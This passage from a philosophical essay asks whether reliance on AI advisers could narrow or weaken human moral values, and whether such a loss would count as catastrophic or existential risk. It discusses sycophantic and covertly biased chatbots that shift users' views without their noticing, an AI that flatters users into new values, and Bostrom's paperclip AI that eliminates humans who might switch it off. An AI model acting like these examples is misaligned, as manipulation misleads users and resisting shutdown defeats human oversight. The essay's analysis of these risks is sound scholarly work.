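| New disagreement per round (s) | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 16.0 |

In the long run, the standard deviation is proportional to s, so halving the amount of independent thought halves the remaining disagreement. A smaller s also slows recovery. If everyone stopped using the AI after reaching the long-run level, the old variance would return in about 6 rounds with s = 5, but in about 90 rounds with s = 2. This connects premise (3) to the claim about skill in premise (2). If reliance on AI also makes people less able to form their own moral views, s falls, and the population loses more of its variety and takes longer to regain it.

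The model leaves out conversation between people, which can create agreement without any AI. In Morris DeGroot's classic model, people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions and normally end up agreeing completely. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later assumed that people stay partly attached to their first opinions, and in their version disagreement usually lasts. Both results are about how people combine opinions, so they don't show how stubborn real people are about loyalty or honesty.

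*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) applies similar mathematics to writing style. If everyone adapts fully to one model, the differences between writers shrink exponentially. If each writer also has a preferred style and moves only part of the way towards the model's, some variety survives. When all writers conform to the same degree, letting the model learn from them changes the style they converge on but not how far apart they remain. If values behaved similarly, a single shared adviser would be enough to make people's values more alike even if it never learned from anyone, and any learning would mainly affect which values people ended up with.

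### What makes the pull strong or weak

The fraction a in the small model stands for several things that differ between people and could change. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list how many providers there are, how similar their models' outputs are, how personalised those outputs are, how varied users' questions are, how many people take up the advice, and how closely they follow it. They predict that homogenisation will be strongest where a few similar models dominate and users have little access to other expertise.

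The number of providers matters only if their advice differs. Sourati and colleagues worry that a few commercial platforms dominate, and ChatGPT's audience of more than a billion gives some support to that worry. More competitors might not help much. *More Is Not More* cites research finding that the loss of variety in models' outputs compounds across providers. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest testing how similar the advice is by giving several models the same dilemmas and varying details such as who is asking and what is at stake. They would then check whether models with similar training recommend the same things in different words.

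High uptake isn't enough to make people converge either, because people with different problems get different advice. Most participants in the British trial said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. But if the woman mentions that her brother has three children and has just lost his job, the chatbot may recommend patience. Two women could then both follow the advice they got, and only one of them would report her brother. They might still converge on something more general, such as the idea that family disputes call for clear deadlines.

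AI could even increase the variety of views in some places. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), another simulation study, found that a neutral model affected groups of similar people much more than mixed groups. The paper suggests this is because similar people would otherwise have reinforced one another's views. In a village where everyone thinks a daughter must obey her father, a chatbot might be the first adviser to disagree.

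Personalisation is the hardest condition to assess, because it can reduce homogenisation while making values harder to change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, studies this with a mathematical model. Each simulated user has an assistant that keeps an estimate of her values. The assistant updates this estimate as she changes, but with a delay, and its advice pulls her back towards it. Friends, random exploration and feedback from her surroundings also influence her. When circumstances change, an assistant that pulls her too strongly towards her earlier values slows her adjustment.

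Suppose a woman tells her assistant at 25 that family comes first. At 40 she has begun to wonder whether she has spent her life covering for her brother. The assistant, which has a record of 15 years of conversations, keeps suggesting ways to protect him, and she trusts it because she feels it understands her. Tomašev and colleagues call something like this a trust trap. In their model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values, even if those shared values no longer fit the world. Her neighbour's assistant might reinforce quite different values, so the population could remain diverse even though everyone's values had become harder to change.

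Tomašev and colleagues built these assumptions into their model and did not test them on people. They also found that assistants that adapt better to change reduce the danger. But their work shows that a population can become locked in while remaining varied. Measures of diversity such as the one Qiu and colleagues used would not detect this.

### Jedlička's objection

Petr Jedlička, at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would push back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which AI slowly leads society to disaster, particularly those of Atoosa Kasirzadeh and of Jan Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that they describe feedback between technology, the economy and politics, but argues that they include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that would slow or stop the process. They therefore depict a society that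 slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The scenarios he criticises cover more than moral life, but the same criticism applies to a feedback loop in which people only absorb what AI gives them.

Jedlička first argues that the effects of AI will depend partly on what people think it is doing to them, because people respond to what they believe is happening. Customers who think a sound bank is about to fail, for example, can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, if parents come to see chatbots as a threat to their children's character, they may restrict their children's use of them, whatever the studies find. Experts and the public already disagree about AI, and Jedlička expects this to continue because of financial interests and because many people feel that AI is intruding on what is distinctively human.

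Some people will also organise against AI. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt companies' training data. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals who lose work to AI may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects a countermovement from people whose jobs depend on AI, and he imagines open conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

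Countries will also differ. Jedlička contrasts the European Union's stricter laws with the looser American approach and the Chinese government's tight control of both technology and public debate. He therefore doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to have a single, permanent result worldwide. If he is right, people in one country could look at another and see that moral life could be different.

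The last part of Jedlička's case comes from psychology. According to reactance theory, people who feel that something threatens their freedom try to restore it. A teenager who feels that her AI assistant is always telling her what to do may start doing the opposite. Jedlička admits that attachment has the opposite effect, because people who grow up with AI companions may come to prefer them and defend their place in society.

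He concludes that the future is likely to branch, with reversals and sudden breaks, and that a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", could come before any technological breakthrough. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect and that protests against AI are not yet large enough to stop its spread. He also accepts that a gradual decline might continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but he warns that this does not guarantee they will do so again.

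One of his own mechanisms also supports premise (3). He notes that early choices can be hard to undo, as when Britain settled on a single railway gauge in 1846. Choices about training data or a chatbot's rules might likewise affect later models.

### Who would object

A defender of premise (3) can reply that resistance requires people who notice a change and object to it. The textile workers knew they were losing wages and which machines to break. Someone whose view of family loyalty has shifted slightly has no comparable loss to identify. Most participants in the experiments with biased writing suggestions did not notice the bias, and many people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot described it as objective. Reactance is also unlikely when people ask for the advice and like what they hear.

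The reply is more serious if AI also weakens moral skill. Noticing is part of that skill, so people might lose some of the ability they need to detect the loss. But this depends on the claim about skill in premise (2), which has little direct support so far.

Even if that claim is true, resistance can begin when only some people notice the change. About half of American adults did not use chatbots in early 2026, and most of them had no plans to start. A grandmother may wonder why her grandchildren all apologise in the same phrases, or a teacher may see that her pupils no longer argue about the ending of a story. People who move between countries or religious communities often make such comparisons. The small model assumes that everyone uses the AI equally. If some people hardly used it, their views would remain different from the AI's, and others could still learn from them.

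Jedlička is therefore probably right that a smooth and universal convergence is unlikely. But his examples, such as the strike over who would write television scripts, are less reassuring about changes that nobody experiences as an injury. People seem less likely to strike over a change in how they think about their brothers.

### Slow, persistent and irreversible change

A slow change in values may not last. People might come to think over 30 years that it is rude to write to a friend without AI's help, and then drop the idea within five years. Slowness matters mainly because each generation may see what it grew up with as normal.

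A change in values is persistent if it outlasts its cause, and one test is whether people return to their old views when they stop using AI. Existing studies run for weeks or months at most. The title of *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a temporary shift in value priorities towards personal concerns. Teng and colleagues found changed moral ratings two weeks after a conversation, although their design does not rule out other explanations. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short dialogues with AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That change was presumably for the better, so persistence is not always bad.

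Habits can also persist because nobody gains by being the first to give them up. Thejaswi and colleagues show how this could happen with writing. Each author benefits from clear, conventional prose without considering what readers lose when everyone sounds alike, so authors may conform more than is good for the group. Something similar might happen with advice. A man who stopped asking a chatbot how to handle his family would suffer from his own mistakes, while everyone else would share the benefit of one more independent opinion.

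There is no evidence that AI has irreversibly changed people's values, meaning that no realistic effort could undo the change. Sourati and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects on thinking are reversible, and note that no studies have followed people long enough to tell. The theorem by Qiu and colleagues describes beliefs that never recover, but only if people keep trusting the AI enough and never correct for the double counting. They mention acceptance of slavery as an example of a harmful belief on which a population can converge. Abolitionists overturned slavery after societies had defended it for many centuries, so even a very persistent moral belief may not be permanent.

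This supports a modest form of premise (3), that changed values could spread widely and take decades to repair, but not the near-permanence that a catastrophe without a death toll would probably require. Moral skill might be harder to recover than values. If people forgot why anyone had valued loyalty to a brother, they could find the reasons in old novels and letters. But if Aristotle is right, they could not learn from books alone how to tell a brother that he has to pay the money back. They would need practice, and preferably help from someone who already knew how.

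## When a change in values counts as a loss

Premise (4) is that changes in people's moral skill and beliefs are a loss, not just a difference. In Gallup polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Someone in the 1958 majority would probably have called this change a moral collapse, but most people now call it progress. Anyone who worries about what AI will do to people's values could also be mistaking progress for loss.

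Asking people whose values have changed does not settle whether the change was a loss. Suppose the woman with the pension problem once thought it shameful to report a brother to the authorities. After years of advice from a chatbot, she reports him and is glad she did. Her earlier self would have condemned her, but neither self is a neutral judge, because she got her earlier view from her family and her later one from the chatbot. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, describes the same puzzle in ordinary decisions. Someone thinking of having a child may expect parenthood to change what she values, and she then has to work out whether her present or future values should guide the choice.

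*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) leaves open whether a moral change is for the better, and refers readers to a 2022 paper by Danaher and Jeroen Hopster on how much future moral revolutions should matter to people now. The prospect of such a revolution is a reason for humility, because later generations may see something that people today have missed. But later generations can also be wrong, so their disagreement with us doesn't by itself show who is mistaken. We need some other way to tell progress from loss.

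There are at least four ways to judge whether a change in values is a loss. We could look at whether the new values are worse, how people came to hold them, whether people can still revise them, or whether lives go worse as a result.

### Whether the new values are worse

The most direct standard is content, under which a change is a loss if the new values are worse than the old ones. The best argument for this standard is that some values are bad however people come to hold them. If a country voted to bring back slavery after a fair and well-informed debate, the debate would not make the result acceptable.

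Religious teaching often judges AI partly by the content of the resulting values, because it starts from a view of what human beings are for. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced a papal letter on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo XIV signed the letter on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the condition of industrial workers, so he presumably sees AI as a change on a similar scale to industrialization.

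Leo had already connected AI with human formation, the Catholic term for a person's growth in mind, character and faith. In a message to a conference on AI and corporate governance in June 2025, he wrote that people should judge AI by what it does for a person's intellectual and spiritual well-being, as well as material. He was concerned about its effects on children's intellectual development, and said that young people need help to reach maturity and responsibility. He also linked intelligence to an openness to life's ultimate questions, and warned against confusing it with access to data.

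If Leo is right, a student could get excellent answers from AI to everything she asks and still be worse off, because she has stopped asking what her life is for. Her marks and mood might not show it. Someone without Leo's faith can share this concern. But his teaching also assumes that humans have a purpose they did not choose, and many people reject that.

The main objection to the content standard is that people have to know which values are better before they can use it. The American majority in 1958 would have applied it with confidence and reached the wrong answer. A defender could restrict the standard to cases where almost everyone agrees, such as the wrongness of torturing someone for fun. That makes it safer but less useful, because many of the changes that AI might bring are disputed. It is hard to say, for example, whether a woman who comes to rank honesty above loyalty to her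 brother has become a better person.

### How people came to change

Another approach is to judge a change in values by how it came about. Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, develops this approach in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts from 2023. Her core claim is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A change is illegitimate, in her sense, if something was wrong with the process that produced it, whatever the merits of the resulting values.

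She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he hears what his friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts offering videos about it. Within weeks, Finley is obsessed.

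Daniel, Elsa and Finley all end up with the same taste. Daniel's change seems unobjectionable because he chose it and could have stopped at any point, while the cult's methods undermined Elsa's ability to choose or stop. Finley's case is less clear because the videos may have shown Finley something worth loving, but the algorithm served a company's interests and may have exploited a weakness for compulsive viewing. Ammann therefore suggests judging a change by how far the person directed it and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She offers this as a starting point rather than a complete theory.

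All this assumes that values can really change, as Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one*. But even if basic values stay fixed and only views about how to serve them change, as some people reply, the process that changes those views can be objectionable. For example, a manipulator could mislead a woman about what her love for her family requires without changing that love.

The process standard is attractive because people who disagree about a result can still agree that someone reached it unfairly. For example, a lawyer can object to a bribed jury without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. The standard also applies to the experiments with biased writing assistants, in which most participants did not notice the bias. The resulting changes in their opinions would be objectionable under Ammann's test even if the assistants had favored the right position on every issue.

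However, the standard may rule out too much. Nobody consents to their upbringing, and adults who marry into a family or join a new workplace often pick up its values without being given an argument for them. If every change of this kind is illegitimate, so are most of the ways people acquire their values. Ammann recognises the problem and wants to test her account on parenting and education. A defender could say that values acquired without reasoning are acceptable as long as the person can later examine them, much as Julia Annas thinks adults should examine the dispositions they picked up as children. But then the legitimacy of a change would depend mainly on whether the person can examine the resulting values, and much less on how they acquired them.

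Some good changes would also fail the test. Ammann accepts that it would normally forbid pressing a magic button that made everyone peaceful. She thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. That is plausible as a general policy, but it would be harder to defend to a mother whose son was about to die in a war.

### Whether people can still change their minds

The other half of Ammann's core claim, about preventing legitimate change, suggests a standard based on people's capacity to reconsider their values. *The Value Change Problem* links this danger to what it calls value collapse. Roughly, people's values shrink to a simplified version, which narrows their attention so much that they no longer notice what might have led them to reconsider. A man might start out wanting to be a good father, let an app score him on it, and eventually pay attention only to what the app can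 count.

On the capacity standard, a change is a loss if it leaves people less able to examine and revise their values. This ability depends partly on moral skill, which people acquire through practice. It also depends on their surroundings, because people who never encounter other views have little to compare their own with.

A change in values counts as a loss if it leaves people less able to discover and correct their moral mistakes. The best argument for this standard is that people are fallible. Anyone, conservative or liberal, who admits that some of their moral views may be wrong has a reason to want to be able to find out which ones. American views on interracial marriage changed partly because people could hear the case against the prevailing opinion and act on it. If an earlier generation had lost that ability, disapproval of interracial marriage would have lasted longer.

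But people who can revise their values can also revise them for the worse. Many would be glad if humanity could never again consider slavery an option. Countries sometimes restrict their own power to change. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would give up its protection of human dignity. Someone who wants people to remain able to revise their values can answer that this rule binds the legislature but doesn't stop anyone from thinking. Germans can still ask what dignity requires and explain why the rule exists. A population that merely found giving up this protection unthinkable could do neither, and would struggle to defend the rule if someone attacked it.

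It is also hard to tell whether someone is unable to consider an option or is firmly convinced against it. A sister who would never consider betraying her brother for money has no defect. One could ask whether she understands why someone else might, whether she can explain her own view, and whether she would reconsider if she learned that he had been violent to his children. A devoted sister could pass all three tests, while someone who could only repeat what her chatbot had told her would probably fail the second.

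### Whether lives go worse

The welfare standard counts a change as a loss if people's lives go worse because of it. Its defenders can say that values matter because of what they do for people. If everyone came to care a little less about family loyalty, and brothers and sisters were all better off, it would be strange to insist that something terrible had happened. The standard also covers losses that are not moral in the narrow sense, such as the loss of chance encounters, which Eisikovits thinks recommendation engines will replace.

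People's wishes can shrink to fit what is available, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen pointed to a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, soon after the Bengal famine, in which far fewer widows than widowers said they were in poor health. Sen thought that people who have long had little can learn to expect little and stop complaining, so he did not conclude that the widows were healthier.

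Something similar could happen to the divorced man who talks to an AI companion at night. Over two years his friends drift away, he stops wanting to see them, and he says he is content. If his welfare consists of feeling satisfied or getting what he wants, he has lost nothing. A survey of people like him might even show an improvement.

Saying that the contented man's life has become worse requires an account of what is good for people whether or not they want it. Friendship would be on most lists of such goods, but people disagree about the rest, and these lists let outsiders overrule the people whose lives they are judging. Many disabled people, for instance, say that their lives go well, and others have often dismissed this as mere adaptation. The contented man could likewise object that anyone who pities him is dismissing his own view of his life.

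Elster thought a preference was suspect if it changed because an option was out of reach and the person didn't notice the change, but not if the person deliberately decided to want less. A monk who gives up his possessions has not fooled himself as the fox has. This distinction would help with the divorced man, since we could ask whether he chose solitude or came to prefer it without deciding to. But we would then be judging the change in his preferences by how it happened, which is the process standard again.

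### Krook's guardian

In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp argues that people would lose something even if AI made their lives much better. He imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than humans and acts in their best interests. It gives excellent advice about careers, medicine and love. People follow this advice, their own skills fade, and humanity eventually lives as if under a legal guardian. Krook thinks this would be an existential loss even though the AI never turned against anyone.

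He says that the argument rests on four assumptions.

1. People have free will and autonomy, meaning that they can direct their own lives, and no reward can adequately compensate for losing it.
2. AI's capabilities are growing exponentially, and it will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it becomes illogical to decide for themselves and get worse results.
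4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will come to favour them and society will resist human decision-making.

The second assumption is stronger than he needs. His argument works if AI gives better advice than people do on most things that matter to them, whether or not it improves exponentially.

Krook supports the third with examples of what people already hand over to AI. The head of the dating app Bumble has explored letting users' chatbots "date" each other to find good matches, and in one study, participants preferred a chatbot's legal advice to a lawyer's. For the fourth, he uses self-driving cars to show how pressure might build. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, and notes that some people already ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. He then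 imagines a car so committed to safety that it won't take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy Sunday night.

The third assumption is hard to reconcile with the first. If nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, it isn't illogical for people to keep making their own decisions and accept worse results. Krook writes that the AI would be "entirely justified" in taking over because humans would choose worse, but that follows only if results are all that matter.

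He can avoid the conflict by treating the third assumption as a prediction about human weakness, and he does say that people seem too eager to trade liberty for convenience. A puzzle popular among AI researchers shows how this could happen step by step. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. Gandhi takes it because he can do a lot of good with the money, but he then objects slightly less to the next pill. Similarly, a man might sensibly let AI choose his insurance, then his holidays, then his doctor, and finally discover that he has given up control of his life, which he would have refused to do all at once.

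### Whether anything could make up for it

Krook's case for the first assumption relies on the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that enslaved people were content, and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. George Fitzhugh wrote in 1857 that enslaved people in the South were the happiest people in the world. Krook replies that a captive can never be truly happy, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery: "Slaves sing most when they are most unhappy".

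Douglass was right about the slaveholders, whose claims were false and self-serving. But if enslaved people were not happy, they lost their freedom without gaining happiness, so we cannot use their case to test Krook's assumption that real happiness would not have made up for the loss. A proper test requires someone who gives up autonomy and gets a large, genuine benefit. Krook seems to think no such person could exist, but he offers little support for this beyond intuition and a comparison with Stockholm syndrome, in which hostages become attached to their captors. He also risks defining true happiness so that unfree people cannot have it, in which case the claim would not be about how they feel.

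Slavery was also wrong for many reasons that have no counterpart in his scenario. Slaveholders beat people, sold their children and lived off their labour. But both cases may involve arbitrary power. Krook draws on the idea that a free person is not subject to the arbitrary power of another, and an enslaved person with a kind master is still subject to it, because the master can change his mind at any time. Whether users of an AI adviser are in a similar position depends on who controls it and whether they can leave. A woman who can delete the app is not in a slave's position, however often she takes its advice. She would be closer to that position if her employer, bank and doctor all required her to follow the app, as they might under the fourth assumption.

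Taken literally, the claim that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy is too strong. People trade away some autonomy all the time. Soldiers agree to obey orders, and patients agree to be unconscious while surgeons operate. Many people would stop driving if it prevented most road injuries, and they wouldn't obviously be wrong. A mother might accept a guardian for the rest of her life if that would save her child. Her sacrifice might be terrible, but it would hardly show that she misunderstood the value of freedom.

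A weaker version, which objects only to giving up all autonomy permanently, is more plausible, because someone who does that can't take it back if they later decide it was a mistake. Someone who gives up some autonomy for a time still can. John Stuart Mill made a similar point about a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill argued that the usual reason for respecting people's choices is their liberty, and this man uses his liberty to end it. But this version amounts to the capacity standard, since it requires that people keep the power to reconsider and no longer claims that nothing could outweigh a loss of autonomy.

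Krook's other main analogy is the singer Britney Spears, who spent 13 years under a conservatorship in which her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule. "I just want my life back," she told a judge in 2021. Her case shows how painful such control can be, but it is not a good test of a guardian who always knows best, because many people doubted that the conservatorship served her interests. She also remembered what she had lost and could say so in court, whereas the people in Krook's scenario might not remember, and might not complain if their preferences had adapted.

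### Two ways to end cruelty to animals

Two imaginary cases show how the standards can lead to different conclusions. In each, most people in a country stop thinking that cruelty to farm animals is acceptable.

In the first case, an AI persuades users with sound reasons. It explains what scientists know about pain in pigs, describes how farms keep the animals, and asks users whether they would accept the same treatment for a dog. It also says that better treatment would raise the price of meat and put some farmers out of business. When users argue back, it answers them fairly.

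In the second case, the AI flatters users and hardly mentions pigs. It tells each user that she is unusually sensitive and intelligent, and that people like her find such cruelty repellent. She enjoys hearing this and soon does find the cruelty repellent.

| Standard | Sound reasons | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A gain | The same gain |
| Process | No loss | A loss |
| Capacity | Probably no loss | A loss if flattery becomes the usual way people form views |
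| Welfare | A gain for animals, at some cost to people | The same, for as long as the new belief lasts |

If cruelty to animals is wrong, both populations have improved equally, judged by the content of their values. The welfare standard also treats the two cases alike at first, provided it counts the welfare of animals, because a larger pen benefits a pig just as much when its owner's customers are motivated by vanity.

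The process standard separates the two cases most clearly. The users who argued with the AI could weigh its reasons and reject them, whereas the others changed because of a pleasant feeling that had no bearing on whether pigs suffer. But if the AI were clever enough to argue the first group just as convincingly into the opposite view, their freedom to reject its reasons would protect them less than it seems to. The process is acceptable because the reasons are sound and people can follow them well enough to check them.

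Under the capacity standard, the answer depends on how many of their views people form through flattery. A single flattering conversation would not destroy anyone's ability to think about animals. But people who formed most of their views this way would get little practice in examining reasons and would have few to offer when challenged. Their views would also be easy to reverse. A meat company could undo the gains for animals by telling them that strong-minded people like them don't fall for sentimental nonsense about pigs.

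Changing people's values through flattery involves a loss, but the change isn't necessarily a loss on balance. Someone might reasonably prefer a country of flattered people who treat animals decently to one where people have thought carefully and are still cruel to animals. A defender of premise (4) therefore has to show that AI changed people's values by a bad method and also compare the damage with any good that came of the change.

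### What a realist and a relativist can accept

Capacity seems to need the fewest contested assumptions of the four standards. Content requires a view of which values are better, and welfare requires an account of what makes a life go well. Process requires a way to separate manipulation from upbringing, friendship and other influences that people don't reason their way into. Capacity requires only the assumption that people may have reason to change their values, because they are mistaken or their circumstances change.

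A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can accept this if she admits that she might be wrong. People who can't examine their values will correct their errors only by luck. A realist who felt certain of every answer might see less need for people to examine their values. She might even welcome an AI that fixed the correct values in place permanently, although she would have to trust its makers to share her certainty.

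Moral relativists think that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or a culture. They cannot say that a future society's values are worse from a neutral point of view, but they can still judge a change by the standards they hold now. They can also point out that most people want to live by values they endorse on reflection, and will find this harder if they can no longer reflect. However, if a culture prizes obedience and regards moral questioning as a vice, relativists would have to accept that losing the capacity for such questioning might not be a loss by that culture's standards.

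The realist and the relativist will agree less about the content of values. In practice, both would oppose reviving slavery, but the realist can say it would be a moral mistake even if everyone came to approve of it, while the relativist can say only that it would be monstrous by standards that he and most people now share.

The capacity standard makes premise (4) easier to defend but makes the whole argument depend on weaker evidence. If AI made a population unable to examine its values, people with very different moral views could agree that this was a loss. But AI would have to weaken people's moral skill, or expose them to so few alternatives that they stopped questioning their beliefs, and researchers have shown neither. The unnoticed shifts of opinion they have found count as a loss mainly under the process standard. A defender who relies on that standard has to explain why unnoticed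 influence from a chatbot is worse than unnoticed influence from a sister or a newspaper.

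## Whether the loss would be catastrophic, existential or societal

Even if dependence on AI left most people with worse moral judgement, and almost everyone agreed that this was a loss, the loss could be small. Premise (5) is that it would be large enough to rank with catastrophic or major societal risks. Whether that is true depends partly on how much people would lose and partly on what "catastrophic" means. Philosophers and lawmakers have defined it and related terms differently, and at least one legal definition excludes moral change of any size.

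### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for the risk of an outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a forum post about these definitions, also quotes his better-known 2012 version, which specifies potential for "desirable future development". Because of the word "desirable", a rich and populous civilisation could still be an existential catastrophe if hardly anything people did in it was worth doing.

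Bostrom was already considering slow changes in 2002, when he described a future in which evolution erodes humanity's potential "or even our core values" (quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). He thought this might take a long time, but that people's near-term choices could make it inevitable.

Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. A change in moral life could directly produce only the third. According to the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, Ord also distinguishes dystopias by who wants them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most or all people want a desired one. If AI changed people's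 values so much that they approved of the resulting dystopia, it would be a desired one. One of Ord's examples of this kind is a world that never recognises some key form of injustice and so goes on committing it.

A slow change could be a catastrophe if it passes a point after which recovery is impossible. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes a passage in which Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". Moral judgement that fades over 50 years has no obvious event, but Ord describes the decisive moment as "the point where we failed", and a slow decline could have such a point even if people notice no change when they pass it.

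The harder requirements are scale and permanence. According to the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse of civilisation is existential only if it is both global and irreversible. A global but reversible collapse would be a global catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a moral decline that affected the whole world for a century and then ended would not be existential, however much people suffered during it.

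How strict the test of permanence is depends on how one defines an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) discusses defining it as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose that humanity has a 60% chance of a very good future, that all other futures are worth nothing, and that a worldwide loss of moral skill reduced that chance to 20%. A very good future would still be possible, so on one reading humanity would have kept its potential, but it would have lost two-thirds of its expected value. A defender of premise (5) should prefer the second definition, because it requires showing only that recovery has become much less likely.

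### Catastrophic and systemic risk in law

Legal definitions have to be narrower so that companies and officials can apply them. *California SB 53* (2025), a law about the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes as helping to create or release weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the developer's control.

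Moral change fails this test because it is not a single incident, does not in itself kill anyone or destroy property, and is not on the list. Even deaths that resulted from it would probably not count. Suppose hospital managers got used to accepting an AI adviser's unfair priorities, and 5,000 patients died over ten years as a result. Those deaths would follow from thousands of separate decisions in hundreds of hospitals, and none would involve a weapon, or a crime or an escape by a model.

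The European Union's AI Act uses the broader idea of systemic risk, which it defines as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and the harm can build up over many incidents.

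The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to meet their duties under the Act. These duties fall on the providers of the most advanced models, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies that follow the chapter must always assess four risks. Three are acute: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation.

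Some moral change could fall under harmful manipulation. That category is meant for strategic efforts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful decision-makers, so it would cover a company that used a writing assistant to shift its users' views on the death penalty. Ordinary flattery is a less clear case, because a chatbot may flatter people without anyone intending to change their values. The category does not cover someone who gets honest, sensible advice every day and slowly loses the ability to do without it, because nobody has manipulated them.

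That kind of loss might still qualify under the Code's wider categories. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that companies must also look for other risks to fundamental rights and societal well-being, such as harm to democratic processes. A population's loss of the ability to examine its values would presumably count too. But the risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a fairly weak chatbot may be enough to make people dependent. In addition, the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers providers of models rather than providers of AI systems, so a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model would fall outside it.

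### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks discussions of existential risk from AI have focused too much on sudden events. She calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis. Its best-known illustration is Bostrom's, in which people tell a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes control of the world's resources to do so and eliminates humans because they might switch it off.

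Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions add up over time and weaken society's ability to cope, until a triggering event, perhaps a modest one, causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. The hypothesis depends on the disruptions interacting. For example, one trading error can set off automated responses across a financial market, and one failed power station can overload others.

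She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its harms.

- Manipulation: faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can't tell whether a message really comes from a friend.
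- Surveillance and lost trust: people censor themselves because they assume that someone is watching.
- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
- Rights infringement: AI systems collect personal data constantly and single people out for discriminatory scrutiny.

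Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people riot. Governments can't coordinate a response because they are dealing with crises at home, and because years of disinformation have left people too divided to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but weaker evidence that it would be irreversible, since most countries resumed fairly normal life within a few years.

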